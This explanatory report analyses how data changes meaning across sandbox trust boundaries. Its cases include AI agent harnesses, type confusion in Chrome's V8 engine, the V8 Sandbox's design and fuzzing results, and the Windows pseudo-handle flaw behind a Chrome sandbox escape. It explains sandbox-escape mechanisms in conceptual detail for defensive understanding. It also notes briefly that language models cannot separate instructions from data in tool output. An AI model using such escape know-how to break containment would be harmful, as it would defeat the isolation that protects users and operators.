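# Data representation confusion and the containment of AI agents

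## How data crosses a sandbox boundary and how its meaning can change

A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what code inside it can read, change or reach. Browsers open web pages in sandboxes, cloud companies run their customers' programs in them, and developers of AI agents use them to run commands written by a language model. The host is the system outside the sandbox that runs it and holds the privileges the sandbox lacks.

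A useful sandbox has to exchange data with the system outside it. A web page has to draw on a screen, a rented server has to use a disk, and an agent that runs a test has to find out whether it passed. A trust boundary is any point where data passes between parts of a system that have different privileges. The host normally checks data that arrives there, but the check only works if the code that later uses the data interprets it the same way as the checking code did. If the interpretations differ, the sandbox can fail even though its isolation is intact. These failures have no standard collective name, so this report uses "representation confusion" for any case in which data gets a meaning other than the one that was checked or intended.

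### Four kinds of sandbox

A modern browser splits itself into several processes, which the operating system keeps apart. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and its *Sandbox* describes a Windows design in which one privileged process, the broker, supervises one or more restricted processes, the targets. The broker is the main browser process, and the targets include the renderers, which run a page's code and draw the page.

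Windows enforces this boundary. Each renderer has a token, a record of the rights that Windows checks when a process requests a file or another protected object. The browser removes nearly all the rights from that token. A "job object" prevents the renderer from using the clipboard or starting other processes. A separate, invisible desktop prevents it from sending window messages to other programs, and an "untrusted" integrity level adds another, partly redundant barrier.

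A process in that state can open almost nothing itself, so the browser opens resources for it and passes it handles, the numbers a program uses to refer to resources that the operating system manages. Some requests also cross as messages. The sandbox library intercepts a Windows call inside the renderer, called the target, and forwards it to the broker, which checks it against a policy, then carries it out, alters it or refuses it, and sends back the result. The target also checks the policy before it sends anything, but Chromium's engineers treat that check only as a way to save time, because they assume that the code in the target is malicious. According to Mozilla's documentation, Firefox uses the same Chromium code with the same division into broker and target. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* describes a considerably different architecture on Android, though there too a trusted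 browser process exchanges messages with less privileged ones.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system, called the guest. The hypervisor, a program on the host, enforces the boundary with help from the processor. Guest code runs directly on the processor, but in a mode where sensitive operations stop the guest and hand control to the hypervisor. An extra layer of address translation confines the guest to its assigned memory. Administrator rights inside the guest give no rights outside it. Most of the data that still has to cross the boundary is device traffic. When the guest writes to its virtual disk, it leaves a request in memory containing addresses and lengths, and software on the host reads the request and does the actual writing. Network packets take a similar route. This host software is one reason to take seriously Chromium's principle that emulation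 and virtual machines do not by themselves provide security.

A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, instead of having their own. The host's kernel enforces the boundary. Namespaces determine which files, processes and network interfaces the group can see, control groups cap its use of memory and processor time, and filters can block particular system calls. Every system call that gets through is a request, with numbers and memory addresses as its arguments, to the kernel, which has full control of the machine. Files also cross the boundary. A container is created from an image, a bundle of archives and settings that tools on the host unpack and interpret before anything inside runs, and operators often share some of the host's directories with the container.

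The in-language script sandbox has the thinnest boundary. A program runs small scripts supplied by its users, in languages such as JavaScript or Python, inside its own process. The language's interpreter, or a library on top of it, limits each script by giving it a short list of functions and no way to refer to the file system or the network. The operating system cannot distinguish the trusted code from the untrusted because both run in the same process. Arguments, return values and errors cross this boundary, and they may be live objects with references that lead back to other parts of the host program. Some designs avoid this by allowing only data-only messages, which contain plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, but no live objects or code.

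### The loop of an AI agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with a harness, ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a request to read a file or run a command.

1. The harness assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of earlier steps.
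2. The model produces text, part of which may be a tool call, commonly a small object with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The harness parses the call, compares it with its rules and carries it out, often by starting a command in a container or a virtual machine.
4. The tool produces output: text, files, an error, a numeric exit code.
5. The harness converts the output to text and adds it to the model's input, and the loop begins again. It ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

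Data changes hands between parts with different privileges at several points in that loop.

| Trust boundary | What crosses | What the receiving side must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Model to harness | The text of a tool call | Where the call begins and ends, which tool it names, what type each argument has |
| Harness to sandbox | Commands, files, settings | Which parts are fixed commands and which are arguments |
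| Outside world to tool | Web pages, documents, data sets | What format the material is in, and whether that format can contain code |
| Sandbox to harness | Output, files, errors | Whether a result is plain data, and which file a path refers to |
| Harness to model | Tool output as text | Which words came from the developer, the user or a tool |

The boundary between model and harness is easy to overlook because the model runs no code. However, the harness usually has file access, network access and passwords for other services, and the model's text steers how it uses them. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw run by the American non-profit MITRE, has a closely matching entry. CWE-1426 describes products that invoke a generative AI component whose output they cannot directly control, and then fail to validate that output well enough against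 their own policies.

If hostile code may be running in the sandbox, the data coming out is as untrustworthy as any web page, and the harness has to parse it on the privileged side. The last step in the loop, when a language model reads the output, is also a problem because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

### Three forms of representation confusion

Version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Three of them match the main forms of representation confusion, though the match is loose in places.

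**Type confusion (CWE-843)** means treating a piece of data as one kind of thing when it is another. MITRE's *CWE-843* describes a product that sets up a resource using one type and later accesses it using a type "that is incompatible with the original type". In version 5.0, MITRE changed the entry's title to "Access of Resource Using Incompatible Type".

Four bytes are enough to show the problem. In hexadecimal (base 16) they are 3F800000. A program that takes them for an integer computes

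3 × 16⁷ + 15 × 16⁶ + 8 × 16⁵ = 1,065,353,216.

A program that takes them for a floating-point number, the usual format for values with a fractional part, divides the same 32 bits into three fields:

| Sign (1 bit) | Exponent (8 bits) | Fraction (23 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01111111 | 00000000000000000000000 |

The sign bit is 0, so the number is positive. The exponent field holds 127, and the format subtracts a fixed 127 from it, which leaves an exponent of 0. The fraction field is zero, and the format puts an implied 1 in front of it, which gives 1.0. The value is 1.0 × 2⁰, or 1.0.

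Both readings are correct, and only the program's own record of what it stored can determine which one applies. Suppose one routine checks that a length is no more than 100 and reads the bytes as floating-point. It reads 1.0 and correctly approves that value. If the next routine reads the same bytes as an integer, it uses a length of more than a billion.

MITRE's demonstration uses the same memory as both an integer and a pointer, which is the address of some text. When the program adds one to the integer, the pointer moves too, and the program prints "ello World" instead of "Hello World". In C and C++, which do not check memory access, the same mistake can lead to reads and writes far outside the intended area. Type confusion can also occur in memory-safe languages. In another of the catalogue's examples, a Perl programmer means to look up one user's role in a table but compares the table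 itself with the word "user". The comparison fails, and the program treats everybody as an administrator. MITRE calls this "a forced example" and adds that there are very few public reports of type confusion outside C and C++, probably because it has been little studied there.

**Serialization ambiguity (CWE-502)** arises when data leaves one program's memory. Serialization turns program data into bytes or text for storage or transfer, and deserialization turns it back. MITRE's *CWE-502* covers products that deserialize untrusted data without sufficiently ensuring that the result will be valid. The danger depends heavily on how much the format can express. Python's pickle format lets an object define how the reader should rebuild it, so just loading a file can run code chosen by the sender. MITRE marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI and machine learning products, and has listed it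 among the 25 most dangerous weaknesses every year from 2019 to 2025.

JSON, the text format in which many harnesses receive tool calls, is much narrower. It has strings, numbers, true, false, null, lists and objects (sets of name/value pairs), and no way to call a function. But Bray (2017) warned in the internet standard RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, against parsing JSON with a programming language's own "evaluate this code" function, which will also run any code in the text.

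A narrow format can still be ambiguous. Tim Bray, the standard's editor, had earlier given a harmless specimen on his blog, in *JSON Lesson* (2013):

```
{ "key":"a345", "key":"b678" }
```

A JSON object can contain the same name twice, such as "key" with the value a345 and then "key" again with the value b678. RFC 8259 recommends unique names but does not require them, and it describes the behaviour of software that receives such an object as "unpredictable". Many programs report only the last pair, b678. Others report an error or fail to parse the object, and some pass on both pairs. If a checker receives both pairs and looks only at the first, but the program behind it keeps the last, the checker approves a345 and the program acts on b678.

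Douglas Crockford, who wrote the original JSON specification, considered forbidding duplicate keys when the standard was being revised. "In a perfect world, we would change the SHOULD to MUST, but we can't," he wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013). He proposed instead that a parser should reject duplicates and, failing that, must take only the last pair. RFC 8259 contains no such rule and only describes what different programs do. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records a complaint that the recommendation against duplicates contradicts the parallel standard, ECMA-404. The complaint was rejected a day later.

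The duplicate key is a small example of a parser differential, in which two programs read the same input and reach different results. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, first define this formally as two parsers, P₁ and P₂, that both accept an input language L but build different parse trees for some valid input w in L. A parse tree records how the parts of an input fit together. They later loosen the definition because in some of their cases w is invalid and both parsers accept it anyway. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, had already described a method of giving two parsers the same input and comparing the trees. This can find disagreements, but ruling them out requires a proof that the parsers are equivalent, and a procedure for proving that exists only for sufficiently simple grammars. Momot,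 Bratus and colleagues count parser differentials as one of two common patterns behind input-handling bugs. The other is "insufficient recognition", where the checking code is unfit to test what the program assumes about its input.

In-band markers are another source of ambiguity. These are control signals carried in the same channel as ordinary data, so ordinary data can imitate them. In JSON, for example, a quotation mark ends a string, so the sender has to put a backslash before any quotation mark that belongs to the text. If the sender omits the backslash, the receiver ends the string too early and tries to read the rest of the text as structure.

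**Values whose meaning changes between two sides of a boundary (CWE-436)** can cause trouble even when both sides parse a message identically. For example, the path /data/report may name one file inside a container and a different file on the host. MITRE's *CWE-436*, "Interpretation Conflict", covers cases where product A handles inputs or steps differently from product B and so takes incorrect actions based on its understanding of B's state. The problem is usually found in firewalls, proxies and anti-virus programs, which have to predict what another program will do with the traffic. Its parent class is titled "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", and neither program need contain a bug on its own. In one of MITRE's examples, Perl treats the null character (the character with the value zero) as an ordinary character, while C treats it as the end of the text,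 so the two can disagree about where a string ends when a Perl program passes it to a C function.

Numbers can also change meaning between programs. Ali and Smith describe a flaw in how Android checked application packages. One program verified a package and another extracted it. Both read a 16-bit length field, but the extractor treated it as unsigned and the verifier treated it as signed, so the verifier read large values as negative. Sixteen 1-bits, for example, are 65,535 when unsigned and −1 when signed. As a result, the verifier looked for the contents in the wrong place and could approve bytes other than the ones the extractor unpacked.

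Numbers in JSON can also change meaning, though less noticeably. Bray notes that programs which store numbers in the common double-precision format agree exactly on integers only up to 2⁵³ − 1. Such a program will round 9,007,199,254,740,993, which is just above that limit, to 9,007,199,254,740,992. If the number identifies a customer's record, one side of the boundary approves an action on that record and the other side carries it out on the record numbered one lower.

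MITRE's catalogue classifies these flaws somewhat differently from the three forms used here. It lists parser differentials (CWE-1471) under interpretation conflict (CWE-436) rather than deserialization, so the duplicate key strictly belongs there. The Android flaw is also a parser differential, as well as a plain programming mistake. Ali and Smith don't claim that their own categories are mutually exclusive, and these three forms shouldn't be assumed to be either.

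### Failures of other kinds

Many sandboxes fail without any confusion about meaning, most commonly because they are misconfigured. Someone shares the wrong directory with a container, or leaves a sensitive file open to every user, and the sandbox enforces a bad rule correctly. Chromium's engineers state that their Windows sandbox mechanisms are effective provided that no critical resource has misconfigured security. They also note that disks in the old FAT format effectively have no access rules to enforce. Correcting the settings fixes a misconfiguration, but it doesn't help when two programs read the same message differently.

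When an attacker uses stolen credentials, the receiving system again interprets its input correctly. A stolen access token, for example, still means what its issuer intended, but the wrong person holds it. After several break-ins at software providers, Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni described such tokens as a "skeleton key" to thousands of customers' accounts, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

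Plain buffer overflows are harder to distinguish from representation confusion. In the basic case, which MITRE lists as CWE-120, a program copies input into a fixed area of memory without checking its size. The program interprets the bytes correctly but copies more than the memory can hold. Such errors remain common, and SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that out-of-bounds writes, the broader category, ranked fifth. But type confusion can also lead to an out-of-bounds write, and MITRE suspects that it is the root cause of some flaws reported as "memory corruption", so an advisory's label is not enough to identify the kind of flaw. The fix is usually better evidence. Adding a missing size check suggests an overflow, while changing how the code interprets the bytes suggests representation confusion.

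## Chrome's JavaScript engine: objects treated as the wrong type

V8 is the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript and WebAssembly code in web pages. Developers compile programs written in languages such as C++ into WebAssembly, a compact low-level format. V8 runs inside a renderer, which is a restricted process, so an attacker who takes control of V8 needs another flaw to get out. The server platform Node.js and the desktop framework Electron also use V8. Type confusion keeps recurring in V8, largely because of how JavaScript engines achieve their speed.

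### Guessing types to run faster

A JavaScript variable has no fixed type. The expression a + b can add two numbers, join two pieces of text, or call a function that the page's author attached to an object. The engine can only determine which when it runs the line. An interpreter repeats this check every time the line runs, which is slow.

Modern engines avoid most of that work by speculating, as *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains. The engine first runs a function in an interpreter and records the types it encounters. If the function runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code specialised for those types. If a and b have always been small integers, for example, the machine code can add them almost directly. V8 has an interpreter and several compilers, each slower to start than the last but producing faster code. In Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey,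 the JIT compilers make JavaScript run 3.5 to 7 times faster.

A function may later receive different types from those it received before, so the compiler adds checks. Google security researcher Samuel Groß (2025) gives an example in the slides for his talk *JS Engine Security in 2025*. His compiled function looks up an element of an array, but first checks the compiler's guess that the index is a small integer. If the guess is wrong, the engine leaves the specialised code and continues in a slower tier, such as the interpreter. The answer is still correct, so a wrong guess only slows the program down as long as a check catches it.

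Checks also take time, so the compiler removes the ones it can show to be redundant, such as a second test that an index lies within an array. To do this safely, it needs an accurate model of everything that can happen between the two tests. This is difficult in JavaScript because operations that look simple can run other code. For example, converting an object to a number may call a function that the page's author wrote, and that function may change the array. If the compiler's model leaves this out, the compiler can remove a check that was needed.

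The machine code then continues with outdated information about what is in memory. An engine stores an object as a block of bytes, with its fields at fixed distances from the start. Suppose one type of object keeps a number in its second field and another type keeps a memory address there. If code specialised for the second type receives an object of the first type, it will use the number as an address. This is the same error as reading a floating-point number as an integer, except that whoever wrote a hostile page may have chosen the number.

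### Why a memory-safe language does not cover compiled code

V8 is largely C++. Rewriting it in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not be enough to prevent memory corruption, as the V8 team explained in its 2024 blog post *The V8 Sandbox*. Rust's guarantees would cover the engine itself but not the machine code that the engine generates while running.

The team's example is an invented function that replaces certain numbers in an array with words. If an engine programmer writes the function by hand and forgets that a conversion can shorten the array, a memory-safe language would probably stop the bad write. If the function is in JavaScript and a JIT compiler written in Rust makes the same mistake, the compiler breaks none of Rust's rules, because it never accesses memory incorrectly itself. It produces the wrong instructions, and the memory error happens later, when the processor runs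 them. Sharma and colleagues make the same argument about range analysis, the step in which a compiler works out what values an index can have. A mistake there can remove a bounds check from the generated code, whatever language the compiler is written in.

Memory tagging is a hardware feature that attaches matching labels to pointers and to memory and stops the program when the labels differ. The V8 team doesn't expect it to help much here either, because attackers can discover the labels through side channels (indirect signals such as timing) and V8's shortened pointers have no spare bits to hold them.

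The other remedy is to switch the JIT compilers off, which Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft's Enhanced Security Mode do for users who want extra protection. This slows JavaScript down and addresses only part of the problem. In slides from 2025, Groß attributed about half of the known exploitable V8 bugs to JIT compilers, and warned that halving the number of bugs does not halve the number of exploits. According to Sharma and colleagues, 5 of the 12 exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025 would have worked even with the JIT disabled.

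### The record of exploited bugs

The V8 team reports that every Chrome exploit caught in the wild from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of those initial vulnerabilities were in V8. *The V8 Sandbox* (Groß, Lippautz and colleagues, June 2025) repeats these figures without extending them. The figures cover only detected attacks.

Groß, in a history he calls subjective, places most of the bugs before about 2017 in the engine's built-in functions, where they were fairly shallow and local. The bugs then moved into the optimising compilers and became much more complicated. A third group appeared around 2023, when WebAssembly gained its own objects, type system and garbage collection (automatic recovery of unused memory).

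Type confusion alone is harder to count, because the 12 exploits in 2025 include every kind of bug in the engine. At least one case is confirmed for 2026, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-85046, which Google patched on September 3. *Google Patches 6th Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's advisory describes it as type confusion in V8 and acknowledges an exploit in the wild, but that Google had shared no details of the defect. The bug has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and lets an attacker run code "inside the sandbox", according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*. That phrase probably refers to the renderer's process sandbox.

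Five days later Google released Chrome 153, which had 230 security fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). One of them fixed CVE-2026-87491, another V8 flaw that attackers were already using. It was an out-of-bounds write that Google rated only medium in severity, according to The News International's *Google fixes Chrome security flaw already being used against users* (2026). The eighth exploited Chrome flaw of the year was outside V8, in the code that handles XML documents. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released (Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*).

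At least one of the eight exploited flaws that Google had patched by November 10, 2026 was a V8 type confusion. The number may be higher, since advisories do not always label type confusion as such. The V8 team says the engine's vulnerabilities are often subtle logic mistakes that lead to memory corruption, and rarely "classic" memory errors.

### Confining the damage to one region of memory

The V8 team assumed that such bugs would continue and tried to limit what they could damage. The V8 Sandbox is a reserved region of memory inside the renderer process, separate from the process sandbox around the renderer. It contains V8's heap, which holds most JavaScript objects. The rest of the process, including the engine's own C++ data and the generated machine code, stays outside. *Sandboxing V8*, a set of slides by Groß from December 2022, says the aim was to make a full attack on Chrome that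 began in V8 require three vulnerabilities instead of two.

According to the V8 project's README for the sandbox, the design assumes that an attacker can change any memory inside the region at any moment, even while trusted code is using it. It also assumes that the attacker can read memory outside the region, for example through side channels. The sandbox therefore tries to prevent only harmful writes outside the region and does not keep secrets from code in the same process. This limitation matters less because browsers such as Chrome and Firefox put different websites in different processes, so a renderer should hold little that belongs to another site.

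**Offsets** replace raw pointers to anything inside the region. An attacker who changes a raw pointer, which holds a full address, can direct the engine anywhere in the process. An offset is a distance from the start of the region. In the usual configuration the region is one terabyte, or 2⁴⁰ bytes, and offsets have 40 bits. Groß (2024), in *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, shows the conversion. The processor loads a 64-bit value v, discards its lowest 24 bits and adds the rest to the region's starting address:

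address = base + ⌊v / 2²⁴⌋

Since v is always less than 2⁶⁴, the amount added is always less than 2⁶⁴ / 2²⁴ = 2⁴⁰, so the resulting address is inside the region whatever an attacker writes into v. The conversion therefore needs no bounds check, which a compiler could wrongly remove.

**Pointer tables** handle references to objects outside the region. The table is also outside the region and stores the addresses of those objects, while an object inside the region holds only an index into the table. An attacker can change the index but cannot put a new address in the table.

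Indexes alone would still allow type confusion. If an attacker replaced one valid index with another, the trusted code would get the address of a real object, but possibly one of the wrong type. Each table entry therefore contains a type tag as well as a pointer, and the engine compares the tag with the type the code expects. According to Groß's 2022 slides, this adds roughly one memory read for the table and one bitwise AND for the type.

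A simplified example shows how one AND can be enough. Suppose the table stores a four-bit tag in the unused top bits of each address, 0011 for image data and 0101 for sound. Code that expects image data combines the tag with 1100, the inverse of the image tag:

| Entry in the table | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image data | 0011 AND 1100 | 0000, a usable address |
| Sound | 0101 AND 1100 | 0100, an invalid address |

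In the second case the leftover bit makes the address unusable, and the program crashes before it can misread the object.

The team extended these ideas to code. Generated machine code, the information describing it, and the interpreter's bytecode (the compact instructions that the interpreter runs) all had to move out of memory that an attacker might edit. The team also put function pointers into a table. In Groß's 2024 diagram, that table held only addresses, and he listed mismatched function signatures (the number and types of arguments that a function takes) among the unsolved problems. His 2025 diagram shows a signature beside each address, so function pointers now carry the same sort of label as data pointers.

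In 2024 the V8 team measured the sandbox's overhead at about 1% or less on Speedometer and JetStream, two standard browser benchmarks, compared with about 1.5% in late 2022. By then, Chrome had enabled the sandbox by default on 64-bit systems for roughly two years, even though it was incomplete. In March 2024 Google began paying outside researchers for ways around it, and the team called Chrome 123 a sort of "beta" release for the sandbox. Groß described it as "~v0.95" in 2025, with most design problems solved but implementation errors remaining.

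### Testing the code that reads the region

Those errors are mostly in trusted code. Code outside the region constantly has to read objects inside it, and much of that code was written before the sandbox existed, when V8's programmers could reasonably trust the data in those objects. The V8 team gives the example of a function that lists an object's properties. The function allocates space for the total number of properties, then copies in the ones stored directly in the object, reasonably assuming that there are no more of these than the total. But both counts are in memory that an attacker can now change. The fix is to add an explicit size check before each copy.

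Bars, Schloegel, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes systematically in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Ordinary fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of odd inputs, are poorly suited to this job because they attack from the outside, generating strange JavaScript and waiting for a crash. The V8 Sandbox is meant to hold after that first attack has succeeded, so the researchers needed to simulate an attacker who already controls the region's contents.

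Their tool, SbxBrk, interferes when trusted code reads from the region. The researchers modified the compiler that builds V8, and V8's own generator of machine code, so that every read that might touch the region first checks whether the address is inside it. If the address is outside, the read proceeds normally. If it is inside, SbxBrk can alter the stored value before the read by applying exclusive-or (XOR) with a mask, which flips the bits where the mask has a 1. For example, if the stored four-bit value is 0101 (5) and the mask is 1000, the trusted code receives 1101 (13). A mask of zeros changes nothing, so the program can run normally until it reaches an interesting point. SbxBrk keeps the masks that cause V8 to execute new paths through its code and varies them further.

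The number of reads indicates the size of the boundary. V8's C++ code contained 1,430,287 load instructions in one build. Automatic analysis could show that a little under half never touched the region, which left 742,225 that might. During start-up, the engine read from the region 193,639 times before it ran the first line of a page's script. The researchers had to skip this start-up phase, and when they didn't skip it, SbxBrk found no bugs in three days.

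For comparison, they adapted Fuzzilli, Google's JavaScript fuzzer, so that it could also alter memory in the region. They ran each tool ten times for three days. The adapted Fuzzilli found one bug and SbxBrk found six, including that one. The comparison was uneven because the researchers say their Fuzzilli extension was not sophisticated, but it does show that the boundary's remaining bugs were not all easy to find.

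Longer runs brought the total to 19 security bugs. Google had fixed 17 by publication, and the other two duplicated existing reports. The paper's short descriptions allow a rough grouping by the assumption that failed:

| What the trusted code assumed | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A value would be the same when read a second time | 4 |
| A stored option would be one of those the programmers had defined | 4 |
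| Arithmetic on a length or another number would not overflow | 4 |
| Text or a number would fit in the space set aside for it | 4 |
| Memory would still be in use | 2 |
| A table index would be the one just written | 1 |

The first group, called double fetches, is probably the least intuitive. In one case, a sorting function read an array's size once to decide how many elements to sort and again to decide how much memory to set aside for a copy. In a normal program the two sizes always agree, but under the sandbox's assumptions another thread can change the array between reads, so checking the first value doesn't validate the second. The safe pattern is to copy the value into trusted memory once, check the copy and use only the copy.

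The second group is closer to ordinary type confusion. Programmers often represent a choice among a few named options as a small number. If only 0, 1 and 2 have meanings, a function may handle only those values, and in C++ its behaviour on receiving a 7 can be undefined. This isn't a problem while only V8 writes the number. After the researchers reported several of these cases, the V8 project opened a general issue to strengthen how it reads such values.

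The single bug in the last row shows why reading source code may not be enough to find these problems. V8 wrote an index into the region and used it immediately afterwards. An optimised build would probably keep the index in the processor, where an attacker could not affect it, but the unoptimised build that the researchers were testing read it back from the region, even though the source code was the same. To see how common such differences might be, they built V8 with two versions of the same compiler about six months apart and found that 2.84% of the 260,434 source lines that read memory produced a different number of reads. Perhaps few of those lines contain a bug, but a compiler update can move the trust boundary even if nobody edits V8.

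None of the 19 bugs alone would let a web page attack Chrome, because the test assumes that the attacker has already corrupted the region. But they show that trusted code has to treat each read from the region as new input from an adversary, even when it is reading something it wrote a moment earlier. In these cases the region's isolation worked as designed, and the failures came from what the code outside did with the data.

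In 2024, the V8 team hoped that memory-safe languages and hardened libraries could prevent or mitigate sandbox bypasses, because nearly all the known ones were simple memory errors, such as missing bounds checks. The results give this hope some support, since most of the 19 were also errors of this kind. Rust may therefore be more useful for the code around the sandbox than for the compiler whose mistakes made the sandbox necessary.

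### From correct compilers to contained ones

In January 2026 Groß described this change of approach in general terms in the keynote at PriSC, a workshop on secure compilation. According to the abstract (Groß (2026), in *The V8 Sandbox*), the team changed the security goal "from compiler correctness to runtime containment" instead of trying to formally verify V8's whole optimisation pipeline. This separated the compiler's security from its complexity, so engineers could add an optimisation without having to prove that it never removes a necessary check.

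The case for this is partly practical. Researchers have proved individual JIT optimisations correct and built simpler verified compilers, but Sharma and colleagues say that extending these methods to production browsers needs more work. Bugs are also becoming easier to find. Groß reported in 2025 that Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, was discovering V8 bugs that fuzzers missed or struggled with, and that at least one of these bugs also bypassed the sandbox. Sharma and colleagues describe browser makers "scrambling to fix the firehose of bugs" in JavaScript engines, including some found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

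The Mohabi paper describes V8's containment as partial and frequently bypassed, and argues that improving it step by step is unlikely ever to produce a sandbox that attackers cannot get around. Mohabi is a version of Firefox that instead puts the whole JavaScript engine, including its C++ code, inside a memory region. Added instructions confine the engine's writes and jumps to that region, and a separate program checks the machine code to make sure none of them is missing. This causes a slowdown of 24.82% on JetStream and 24.43% on Speedometer. V8's figure of about 1% comes from a different browser and different versions of the tests, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is large enough to explain why Google chose the faster design. Groß plans a somewhat similar change to V8, using processor features that would stop JavaScript code from writing outside the region and leave only a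 smaller set of privileged components able to do so.

Mohabi reduces the problem of trusted code reading untrusted objects, but also moves it. Much of V8's engine is trusted code that reads such objects, whereas in Mohabi the engine is untrusted and the rest of Firefox does the reading, through an interface of 2,250 functions called from many more places. Firefox's developers did not design that interface for isolation, and the browser shares many data structures with the engine and implicitly trusts their contents. Sharma and colleagues added safety checks to some of the data the engine returns, but they describe complete coverage as an open challenge and suggest that a narrower interface would make the checking much simpler.

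## Chrome's process messages: a number with a second meaning in Windows

An attacker who takes over V8 and escapes the V8 Sandbox still controls only a restricted renderer process. Chromium's engineers divide the browser into processes to limit what its code can do, because they think it is nearly impossible to reason about everything so much code might do with every possible input. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky found an espionage group exploiting a mistake in how Chrome's browser process passes handles to renderers on Windows.

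### What Mojo carries

Mojo is Chrome's general message system, separate from the lower-level channel that forwards individual Windows calls to the broker. Chromium's *Mojo* explains that developers define an interface, the messages that one component accepts from another, and Mojo generates code in C++ and other languages to exchange them. Mojo also provides pipes for streaming data, and buffers that two processes can share. A newer library underneath it, ipcz, moves the messages between processes.

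Google already had a widely used message format, Protocol Buffers, but Chromium's engineers rejected it because they also needed to transfer handles, the numbers that refer to system resources. Windows blocks a renderer from opening files, so a file's name is of little use to it. If the renderer receives a handle to a file that the browser has already opened, it can read the file.

On Windows, a handle can refer to a file, a process or a thread (a sequence of instructions running inside a process), among other things. The number normally identifies an entry in a table that Windows keeps for each process, so 84 may refer to a font file in one process and nothing in another. Handles also carry rights. Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* gives the example of two handles to the same process, where one only lets its holder wait for the process to end and the other gives full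 access to the process's memory. Windows checks a process's token when the process opens a resource. After that, holding the handle is generally enough to use the resource.

Sending only the number to another process is therefore useless. Instead, a process with sufficient rights has to call DuplicateHandle, a Windows function that takes a source process, a handle value from that process and a target process. Windows looks up the value, adds an entry for the same object to the target's table and returns the new number, which might be 212. Renderers lack the rights to do this with each other, so the browser process does it for them.

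This arrangement lets a renderer choose one argument of a privileged call. That seems safe because the number should refer to an entry in the sender's own table, so duplicating that entry would only share something the sender already has.

### Numbers that are not in the table

Windows reserves some values that look like handles but have no entry in any table. GetCurrentProcess returns −1, for the current process, and GetCurrentThread returns −2, for the current thread. Microsoft's *GetCurrentThread function (processthreadsapi.h)* calls the result a "pseudo handle" and explains that Windows always interprets it as a handle to whichever thread is using it, with full access to that thread. Pseudo handles are convenient because a program can, for example, change its own thread's priority by passing −2 instead of opening a real handle first.

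The meaning of −2 therefore depends on which thread uses it. Microsoft's *The GetCurrentThread function is like a check payable to Bearer* (2014), a post on the company's Old New Thing blog, compares the value to a slip of paper that reads "You are right here". The slip is correct wherever its owner stands, but it won't help anyone find a parked car. The post addresses programmers who had made honest mistakes, such as saving the value in one thread and using it in another. It also raises the worry that Microsoft's documentation of the function was so long that people skipped the explanation.

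The value −1 is worse, because some Windows functions also use it to report failure. Chromium's guidelines describe how this could cause a leak without any attacker. Suppose the browser tries to open a file for a renderer and fails. If the programmer forgot to check for the error, the browser passes −1 to DuplicateHandle as though it were the file's handle. Windows interprets −1 as "the current process", and the renderer receives a handle to the browser process.

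### The flaw behind Operation ForumTroll

Kaspersky noticed the attacks in mid-March 2025. According to Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll*, victims received emails that appeared to invite them to the Primakov Readings, a scientific and expert forum. The links were personalised and worked only briefly, and opening one in Chrome was enough to infect the computer. The targets included media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia. Kaspersky researchers Boris Larin and Igor Kuznetsov reported the flaw, CVE-2025-2783, to Google on March 20, according to Security Affairs, and Google released a fix five days later.

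Kaspersky's first report described the cause only as a logical error in how Chrome's sandbox and Windows worked together. Kaspersky's later report, *Mem3nt0 mori*, explained the error. Chrome's message code already rejected −1 but did not check for −2 or other, undocumented pseudo handles, so it passed them to DuplicateHandle as if they were ordinary handles. In Windows, −2 means "the current thread". When the browser process duplicated it, the result was a handle to the browser's own thread, which the browser then passed to the renderer.

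| Value the renderer supplies | How Chrome's message code treated it | What Windows takes it to mean when the browser duplicates it |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | An ordinary handle | Whatever entry 84 is in the renderer's table |
| −1 | A special value, rejected | The renderer's own process |
| −2 | An ordinary handle | The browser thread that is doing the duplicating |

A program with full access to another program's thread can take control of that program, so this one handle was enough to defeat the sandbox. The restricted token and the other Windows barriers around the renderer still worked, but the browser, which was entitled to a handle to its own thread, passed that handle to the renderer.

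The message carrying the value was correctly formed, with a handle in the field meant for one, so stricter checks on its structure would have made no difference. The mistake was to assume that a value had the same meaning in Chrome's message code as in the underlying Windows function. MITRE catalogues this kind of interpretation conflict as CWE-436. The conflict explains why Kaspersky's researchers were puzzled by an exploit that did nothing "obviously malicious or forbidden". The message code could not have recognised −2 as dangerous without accounting for how Windows would later interpret it.

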